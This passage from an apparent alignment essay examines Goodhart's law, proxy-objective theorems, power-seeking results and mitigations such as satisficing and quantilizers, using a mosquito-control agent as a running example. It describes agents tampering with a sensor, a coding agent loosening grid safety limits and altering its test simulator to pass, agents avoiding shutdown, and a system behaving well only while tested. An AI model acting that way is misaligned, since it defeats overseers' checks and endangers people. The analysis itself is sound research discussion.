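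Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to treat estimates as noisy and combine them with prior expectations. In the example above, the chooser would halve every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which option ranks highest. The choice can change only when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, an option that scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected true value of 2, while a strange new option that scores 6 with an error of standard deviation 3 has an expected true value of only 0.6. A careful chooser would therefore reject the new option.

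A capable system might make this correction by itself, and so avoid untested plans whose benefits it had probably overestimated. But it would only be correcting its estimates of how well plans meet its own objective. The mosquito agent would have no reason to rate the wetland plan lower for harming the town, because its objective is the mosquito count, and it has estimated that correctly.

### When errors have heavy tails

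If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. Of the errors at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a fairly large error combined with a fairly large true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the likeliest explanation for a very high score is a single enormous error, and the true value hardly matters.

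Kwa and colleagues prove this for errors that are independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold t rises,

expected V, given that V + X ≥ t → expected V with no selection at all

This is called "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

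If the true values stay normally distributed but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², one option in 100 has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 1,000. With 1,000 options, the chosen one has an expected true value of less than 0.1, compared with 2.3 before. With a million options, the figure is about 0.003, compared with 3.4. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, describes how the expected true value rises under light selection and then falls back as selection gets stronger. In such a case, widening the choice from a few options to a million leaves people worse off.

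Whether real errors look like this is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty might not help. For example, if the reward model mistakenly gave one answer a reward of a million, a language model that gave that answer once in every 10,000 replies would raise its average reward by about 100 while barely changing its behaviour.

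The two open reward models tested, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. A test on 30,000 sequences of random text was ambiguous, and a targeted search for text with extreme rewards found only small gains. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both models are very small by today's standards. This is modest evidence that some reward models in 2024 did not have the problem, and we can infer little from it about objectives that a system applies to the physical world.

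### From useless to harmful

Even the heavy-tailed result shows less harm than the wider argument requires. The expected true value returns to the average of all the options but doesn't go below it. A commenter under the blog post objected that this isn't very bad, since "it's where we started from". One of the post's authors replied that they meant "catastrophic" in a technical sense, and agreed that the value can't fall below its starting level if error and true value are independent. But the author added that the starting level could itself be terrible, because an average option for a superintelligence might mean irreversibly putting the world into a random state.

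That reply assumes the system draws its options from all possible states of the world. If it draws them from plans that resemble what people have done before, the average option is probably dull and fairly harmless. The theorem can't show which description is right, because it takes the set of options as given.

For selection to leave people worse off than no selection would, the plans with the largest errors must also tend to be the worst for people. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the damage can then be unlimited. If the error's tail is thickest where the true value is most negative, choosing the highest scores means choosing the worst outcomes. The paper also describes independent heavy-tailed errors as harmful, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates that result as "strong Goodhart". For independent errors, though, harm means that further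 selection loses some of the earlier gains, not that people would have been better off with no selection.

The mosquito plans fit the further assumption. If the agent values each one-mosquito drop in the count at $1,000 and ignores everything else, it overrates larvicide by $120,000, tampering by about $1 million and draining by $3.9 million. Tampering resembles the independent case, since it leaves the town almost unchanged. Draining is much worse than doing nothing, and the harm it does is part of the error in its score. A plan that changes more can score higher, but it can also do more damage to things the objective ignores.

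That is a reason to expect error and value to be linked, but there are exceptions. Some sweeping actions have good side effects. For example, draining a marsh might also end a flood risk, and then the agent would underrate it. Assuming that error and value are independent looks no safer in general. A reviewer of the blog post pointed out that smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but indicate nothing in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones. A smile-maximiser would create exactly that kind of world, so smiles would stop indicating happiness rather than just become a noisier measure of it.

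In an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, training a language model too hard against a small reward model eventually made its answers worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depended on the quality of the answers.

Measuring the extreme options more accurately can make the choice worse. Suppose that true values are normally distributed, and that only options with true values between −1 and 1 are measured with error, with a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling option with a huge error. As the number of options grows, the chosen option's expected true value therefore stops rising, whereas it would rise without limit if every option had errors of that size.

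### Objectives that favour extreme options

Three features of an objective make it more likely that the highest score belongs to something extreme.

Omitted costs matter most in the mosquito example. Suppose the counter is secure and the town adds the cost of each plan to the agent's objective but forgets the side effects. Draining the wetland is expensive, so it now scores only 50, in thousands of dollars. Spraying from aircraft scores 600 and beats the sterile males, which score 550. Including one omitted cost makes the outcome less bad, but the town still loses $900,000. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's formal result about omitted attributes assumes that every gain uses up something else.

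A long time span favours actions that are expensive at first but have lasting effects. Suppose that the town must repeat the spraying and the releases every year, while the drains need no upkeep. If the objective covers two years, spraying scores 1,200 and draining 1,000. If it covers three years and nothing else changes, spraying scores 1,800 and draining 1,950, so the agent drains the wetland. Permanent changes are also the hardest for people to reverse.

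The third feature is the lack of an upper limit. A mosquito count can't go below zero, so an agent that reaches zero has little more to gain. An agent told to kill as many mosquitoes as possible has no such stopping point, and would do best to breed more to kill. Without a limit, very unlikely outcomes can also determine the choice. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units is worth 1,000 units on average, which beats a certain 900. Arbital describes a similar system that seems sensible until it is clever enough to consider more exotic possibilities, and then pursues tiny chances of enormous effects. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a limit on the objective doesn't by itself keep an agent from draining a wetland to reach that limit.

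Arbital adds that a function's highest value often lies at a corner of the space of inputs, a point it calls edge instantiation. If every dollar spent on larvicide removes more mosquitoes than a dollar spent on fish, the agent should spend its whole budget on larvicide. But if each further dollar achieves less than the one before, the best plan may be a mixture. A corner isn't necessarily dangerous either, since spending everything on larvicide is extreme only as a way to divide a budget.

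### What a test with few options can reveal

The town would have learned very little about the agent's objective from its good behaviour with four plans. Three agents with different objectives would all choose larvicide from those four: one that cares only about the count, one that cares about the count and the cost, and one that cares about everything the town values. If the town considered the three equally likely before the test, it should still consider them equally likely afterwards, even if it repeats the test a thousand times. With all eight plans and a secure counter, the first would drain the wetland, the second would spray from aircraft and the third would release sterile males.

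A better test can reveal a difference between the agents that a thousand repetitions of the original test can't. Suppose that the engineers offer the same four plans, but with a stronger insecticide fog that brings the count down to 350 at the same cost and with the same side effects. The first two agents now choose the fog, while the third still prefers larvicide, which is worth $480,000 to the town against $420,000 for the fog. But engineers can design such a test only if they have already thought of the side effect that the objective might omit, and a more capable system may find plans with side effects that nobody listed.

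The reason to doubt the agent is that the old tests never made it choose between the count and the town's other interests. This doubt doesn't extend to learning from experience in general. Arbital concedes that nobody expects the mass of an electron to change after a particular date, although logic doesn't rule it out.

Engineers could learn a lot by offering pretend plans to the simple mosquito agent, which isn't hiding anything. That method becomes less reliable if a system can tell pretend plans from real ones. Arbital compares a system that knows it is being tested to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday and will gladly hand over five-dollar bills on Tuesday. An honest partner would hand them over too, so the bills don't show whether someone is honest.

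An agent usually gains options gradually, which gives developers some chance to learn. The mosquito agent might discover how to tamper with the counter years before it could drain a wetland, and the town would then know that its objective was to lower the reading rather than the number of mosquitoes. The warning is useful if the engineers change that objective. If they only put a lock on the counter, the agent will behave well again until it finds another plan that lowers the count at the town's expense.

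## What do the mathematical results prove?

The mosquito example shows that having more options can lead to a drastic action, but its figures were invented to give that result. A theorem is more general because it covers every agent that meets its conditions, though it is relevant to AI only if those conditions are realistic. The argument is about what happens as capability rises, so a theorem supports it most directly if capability is a variable in the mathematics. In most of the theorems below it isn't, because the agent always finds the best plan.

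### How much must a safe objective specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a designer who gives an agent a proxy objective because her preferences are too complicated to write down in full. They ask how much information about her preferences the proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

In the model, the agent chooses a policy, a complete way of behaving, and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. A true reward between −1 and 1 measures how much the designer values each outcome. The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, which is what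 "consequentialist" means here.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best the designer can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or her preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best she can expect from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to her preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange everything within reach to produce a high-scoring image.

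A catastrophe is defined as an expected true reward below some threshold between these two baselines. This definition covers much more than human extinction. If the threshold is just below the contemporary value, an AI that leaves people slightly worse off than they would be without it counts as a catastrophe. The model also assumes that the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial one. The robot example makes this plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

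The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The utility company rewards it for reducing outages and for writing code that passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. The company could ban this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

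The first theorem quantifies the problem using an outcome's attainability, which is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about. Expected attainability is the average of this over the environments the agent might face. In the grid example, an outcome is a full record of everything the agent will observe. Any exact record has a tiny expected attainability because it depends on many events that the agent doesn't control.

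Theorem 1 sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ (1 ÷ highest expected attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline)

The baseline in this formula is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For a threshold v and a baseline b,

KL(v ‖ b) = v log₂(v ÷ b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − b))

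This is zero when v and b are equal, and it grows as b approaches zero. If a proxy carries less information than the minimum, an agent that maximises it perfectly will on average fall below the threshold, though carrying more doesn't guarantee safety.

A toy case in the paper shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, and each has a 1% probability of being safe (worth 1) and is otherwise unsafe (worth 0). Each is attainable with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that 90% of policies lead to a safe outcome, which is consistent with the 1% figure because there are infinitely many policies and outcomes. A randomly chosen policy is then worth 0.9 on average. An agent that maximises a random objective gets whichever attainable outcome ranks highest under that objective, which is worth only 0.01 on average.

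If the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and only those in one randomly drawn group are attainable, the agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. The designer doesn't know which group will be drawn, so her proxy needs to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. A random proxy does this in 1% of them. Raising the share to 50% takes at least KL(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits per group on average. Because the groups have no outcomes in common and all the values are independent, information about one group doesn't help with any other, so a million groups need at least 2.33 million bits.

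### How large is the minimum?

2.33 million bits is about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. A data set can easily hold that much. If the designer conveyed her preferences only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would carry at most one bit, so she would need to make at least 2.3 million choices. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible.

The table shows how the minimum changes when the threshold stays at 0.5.

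| Baseline | Highest expected attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 290,000 terabytes |

Making safe outcomes rarer raises the minimum slowly, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the baseline. Lowering attainability raises the minimum in direct proportion. The minimum is therefore prohibitive only if attainability is extremely low or safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

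Marklund and colleagues think the proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information in practice. They estimate that specifying one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the information needed to find some safe outcome in each group, however long that outcome's full description is. When 1% of outcomes are safe, finding one takes about 6.6 bits. For the formula to require a terabyte per group at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

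Such a number isn't absurd if an outcome is a terabyte of logs, since almost every string of that length is meaningless noise. But a designer could exclude the noise with a short rule. The theorem doesn't account for such rules, because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Independence between outcomes is the least realistic assumption. Under it, an agent could learn how bad a blackout on Monday would be and still know nothing about how bad one on Tuesday would be. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of a whole cell.

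Suppose each cell contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, the chance that a cell contains at least one attainable outcome is about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. But if similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, the chance for the whole cell is still one in a million, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues consider the second case more natural, and conclude that generalising from one outcome to similar ones is unlikely to solve the problem.

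This reasoning works for narrow cells. A broad cell might contain every future in which the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of those futures. If all the futures in the cell had the same value, the minimum would be only two or three bits. The agent would still have to know which futures belong in the cell, and Theorem 2 doesn't count that knowledge. The hard part could therefore be teaching the agent what "nobody gets hurt" covers, which the theorem doesn't measure. Language models learn from terabytes of text, much of which reflects what people value.

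The theorem also requires the designer's values to be independent of what is attainable. Real engineers build safeguards that make many of the worst outcomes harder to reach, which would help the designer. But destroying something is often easier than building it, which would make the outcome worse for the designer.

In the model, an agent whose objective scores every outcome equally can still cause trouble, even though it has no reason to act, because of a technical rule about ties. It picks the outcome that comes first in a fixed list and uses all its knowledge to bring it about. If it fell back on a fixed policy instead, the empty objective would typically be as harmless as the robot on the floor, and the gap between the two baselines would disappear. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends partly on what an agent does when it has no preference.

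The large multiplier comes from fixing the proxy in advance. In the toy case, a designer who waited until she knew which group was attainable would need 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the objective in advance is not the best approach, though changing it later requires an agent that will accept the change.

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent knows the whole environment and always finds the best policy, so they don't show how the danger changes as a weaker agent improves. Only Theorem 3, on limited optimisation, includes a quantity for how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. The paper acknowledges that such a system doesn't explicitly maximise an objective.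 Whether it would behave as if it did is an open question.

### Objectives that omit something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that, like the mosquito agent's, omit some of what people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot keeps improving a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and always increases with each of them.

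The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included attribute, so the state wouldn't be final.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with the floor for each attribute set at zero.

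| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first eight points of improvement in the proxy raise the overall value to 20, its maximum. The next four lower it to 14.1, which is less than it was at the start. A company that judged the system on its early results would have good reason to keep improving the proxy.

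The loss in this example is small because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers much larger losses. It assumes that the set of possible states worth at least a given amount to people is always compact. In practice, this means that no attribute can move without limit in either direction while people stay above a fixed level of value. Under this assumption, for any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually push people to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

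A simple budget fails this condition. Suppose the four attributes must add up to at most 16 and people care only about the total. The robot could move units from well-being to revenue forever, and the total would stay at 16. The theorem applies only if extreme trades eventually leave people worse off. This seems realistic for things like food and safety, since no amount of advertising revenue would make up for having neither.

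The result implies a catastrophe only if the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute is catastrophic, such as human extinction, and the attribute competes with the proxy for resources. An online recommendation system competes for people's attention but hardly for their air. A robot with an unlimited demand for energy and materials might eventually compete for everything.

The theorem represents capability only indirectly, as the time the robot spends optimising. The longer it optimises, the closer it gets to the extreme state. But the set of possible states is fixed, so the theorem doesn't describe a system that discovers new options.

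### Do most goals favour power?

Other theorems start with an agent whose goals are unknown. The best known come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad explains in detail. The agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

Suppose an agent can turn left into a single end state, where it is shut down, or turn right and then choose between two other end states. If the rewards for the three end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is optimal two times in three. With 99 end states on the right, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

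The theorem doesn't depend on a particular distribution. For example, three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the end states in six ways. The shutdown state gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the states on the right gets it in the other four. More generally, suppose that one region contains a copy of another, once the states are relabelled, and that the agent can reach each region only by choosing it now. Then entering the region that contains the copy is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as entering the other, however much the agent discounts future rewards.

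A companion theorem shows, in the same sense, that states with more options give the agent more power. Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could expect from its best plan, leaving out the reward for its current state and rescaling for time. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one end state has a power of 1/2, and a state that leads to a choice of two has a power of 2/3.

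Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care enough about the future will also gather resources at the expense of others.

The agent in these theorems always follows an optimal policy, so capability isn't a variable. The nearest equivalent is the number of states the agent can reach. If greater capability adds states on the right, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown falls from 1/3 towards zero. But the extra states could all be harmless to people.

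Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from permanently disempowering humanity. Under the theorem's definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales could seek power.

He also proposes an easy way to reverse the result. Engineers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the small example, ten dream states would make Dreamland optimal ten times in twelve. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can therefore make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see the dream states as much alike, the number of states was never a good guide. A defender could reasonably reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that are likely to matter for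 an agent's goals, but this reply relies on knowing something about those goals.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on reshuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes most of the reshuffled versions favour some crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. As with MIRI's counting argument, predicting what real systems will do requires a further premise about what training tends to produce.

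An earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), discusses a different model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources to wherever they add most to its total score. The agent is willing to drain any region whose state it doesn't care about. This is closer to a catastrophe for people, but the model assumes the agent is indifferent, so it can't show that real systems would be.

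Thorstad also reports work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who assumes very little about an agent's designers. Gallow finds that only a few aims are then common to many goals: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Disempowering people doesn't clearly follow from any of these, and it could even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

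Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence. He models an agent that maximises expected utility and faces a sequence of choices ending in one of finitely many outcomes. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that rewards add up over time. He treats the utilities of the outcomes as random, and assumes that every reshuffling of them is equally likely, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

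Tarsney defines one option as giving more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and more. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose such an option. Suppose that one path leads only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. If it prefers B, it takes the second path. If it prefers A, the paths are equally good and it picks one at random. If A and B are never exactly equal in value, it takes the second path 75% of the time.

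The result is stronger when an option extends what the agent can achieve in every direction, as extra money or computing might. A random agent then almost certainly chooses that option, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Gallow warns that such results become trivial if "power" simply means an ability to get what one wants that has no downside. Tarsney accepts that the mathematics is elementary but argues that it lends some support to the more specific claims about survival, information and resources. He also grants that real choices rarely fit these definitions, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

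He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. Which option looks more powerful depends on how many outcomes the agent likes. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11.

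An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, each friend in a group ordering a pizza has absolute power over it, because the others would defer to whatever toppings that friend asked for. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't prove when this competition would lead an AI to disempower people, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

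Tarsney's theorems have no variable for capability either, but their predictions are strongest for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no other position is better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and would tempt most such agents unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. Greater capability therefore strengthens the case for expecting power-seeking if it brings near-absolute power within reach. The theorems predict much less about capable agents that live among many strong rivals, as powerful people do today.

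## Which goals and designs would break the link?

Step 5 of the argument is that nothing in a system's goals or design keeps it from carrying out the drastic plan that scores highest on its objective. In most of the theorems this is true by assumption, because the agents always choose the highest-scoring plan. But engineers don't have to build systems that choose this way. A system could find the plan to drain the wetland, predict correctly that the mosquito count would fall to 50, and still use larvicide.

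### Settling for good enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the town secures its counter and asks for a nightly count of 500 or lower. Draining the wetland then scores no better than larvicide, so the objective no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer draining.

The outcome depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. If it considers familiar plans first and takes the first acceptable one, the link is broken, because it will use larvicide however many new plans a more capable version can think of. If it picks at random, new options still matter. Of the original four plans, only larvicide and fog meet the target. The wider set adds sterile males, aerial spraying and draining, which raises the chance of a drastic action from zero to 40%. And if the town asks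 for a count of 75 or lower, only draining meets the target.

A modest target also doesn't help if the agent maximises its chance of reaching it. Suppose larvicide has a 95% chance of bringing the count down to 500 and draining has a 99.9% chance. The agent will drain the wetland for the extra certainty, much as Bostrom's system keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The incentive to drain remains unless the agent also settles for a good enough probability.

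*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues to satisficers. In the earlier example, an agent could reach three end states, including shutdown. Suppose their values are 1, 2 and 3 in a random order, and the agent picks at random from those worth at least 2. It will choose shutdown one time in three, as often as a maximiser would. Thorstad's objection applies too, since real agents don't have randomly reshuffled goals.

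A commenter on the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* compares this kind of limit to pass/fail grading. If a teacher's pay keeps rising with pupils' test scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If everyone above a cut-off gets the same bonus, good teachers can expect to earn it without teaching to the test. The commenter accepted that this depends on teachers caring somewhat about real learning. Likewise, a satisficing agent that places no value on the wetland has no reason to spare it.

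### Rules about actions

An objective can also score a system's actions instead of their results. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological and give the example of training a system to imitate human actions.

An AI that imitates a pest-control officer has no reason to exploit a loophole in a ban, because it only tries to do what the officer would do next. Greater capability should make its imitation more accurate, not more extreme. An agent that minimises the mosquito count would still gain from any loophole in a ban added to it, such as diverting the stream that feeds the wetland.

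The drawback of imitation is that it finds few new solutions. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how, but nobody can demonstrate the cure for the agent to copy. If no officer has ever released sterile males, the imitator won't either, and the town misses its best plan. According to *when to use quantilization*, imitation can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", which thinks like a person but faster.

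An AI that imitated people but worked faster would still be very valuable, and it could also be dangerous. People have drained many wetlands to get rid of mosquitoes, so an accurate imitator would sometimes propose draining them. Thousands of fast copies of an ordinary official could do a lot of damage before anyone reviewed their work. In practice, developers first train language models to imitate people by predicting human text, and then usually reward them for good results, which brings back an objective based on outcomes.

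### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising an objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which states how often people take each possible action. It ranks these actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those, with common actions more likely than rare ones.

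Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property that makes this safer:

chance that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ chance that people take it ÷ q

Multiplying each action's chance by the harm it does, and adding up over all actions, gives the main guarantee:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from ordinary actions ÷ q

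Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 is a disaster that costs $3 million, and the others do no harm. A plan drawn at random then does $300 of harm on average. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the top 100 plans in every 10,000. If the disaster is among them, the chance of drawing it rises to one in 100, and the expected harm rises 100-fold to $30,000. A maximiser would choose the disaster every time if it scored highest.

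The table gives the average score in standard deviations above the average for ordinary plans, assuming that the disaster scores highest and that ordinary plans' scores are normally distributed.

| q | Average score | Chance of the disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | $300 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% | $3,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1% | $30,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10% | $300,000 |
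| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 100% | $3 million |

Each row multiplies the risk by ten, but the gain in score shrinks. Most of the benefit therefore comes from mild selection.

Taylor also proved that, under the same assumptions, no other method gives a better guarantee. If a system is much more likely than people to take some action, that action could be the one with the hidden harm. Carey notes that even a system that maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to people can have this problem, because it may settle on a single action.

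The guarantee requires a fairly safe base distribution, because multiplying a large risk by a hundred would be disastrous. It also requires that people's demonstrated behavior reflect whatever they left out of the objective. And it weakens if ordinary actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose 1% of plans do $1 million of hidden harm and another 1% do $1 million of hidden good. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only from the harmful 1%, even though the plans look safe overall because their average hidden effect is zero.

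The result also depends on what counts as an action. If the system applies q = 0.01 separately to each of three steps, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely as it was among people. Applying q to whole plans avoids this, but requires a reliable base distribution over whole plans. If that distribution includes only plans that people have used, the system will never choose a new one. It could still drain the wetland, because people have drained others, but it couldn't release sterile males if nobody had done so before.

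*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers, so if its task is to design a better AI, the guarantee may not cover what that AI does.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games and simulations, each with a flawed objective. In a pinball game, for example, a player can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which the designer doesn't want. Carey trained the quantilizers on recordings of people playing and compared them with pure imitators and with systems that maximised the flawed objective. The maximisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation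 in only one task, which involved a hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were only approximate, since they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that limiting optimisation helps, and weak evidence that quantilizers find better solutions than people do.

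### Staying close to a safe starting point

A quantilizer excludes everything below its cut-off, but a system can also shift gradually from a safe starting policy towards higher scores. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses a probability for each policy, together written P, to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is an even mix of the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. The KL term is a penalty that grows as P moves away from P₀. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent keeps the starting mix, and as λ rises, it behaves more like a maximiser. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

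Suppose P₀ contains 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 500 do nothing useful and score 0 on both proxy reward and true value. Another 499 are useful and score 1 on both. The last is drastic, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −20.

| λ | Chance of the drastic policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
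| 2 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.22 | −3.8 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.98 | −19.5 |

Optimizing a proxy a little makes people better off, and optimizing it too much is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that for any limit, however small, on how much information the proxy carries about the designer's preferences, there is a proxy within that limit that improves on the starting mix of policies when optimized with some pressure λ above zero. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

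The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. It shows that true value initially rises as λ increases from zero, and rises faster if the starting policies differ more in value. Some level of pressure therefore helps, but the proof doesn't show how to find that level or how large the gain will be. In the example, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true value collapses, so watching the proxy wouldn't reveal the collapse. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of what people value, so it doesn't cover the mosquito count, whose errors are largest for some of the worst plans.

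Developers already use versions of this idea when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. But Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail if errors in the reward have heavy tails.

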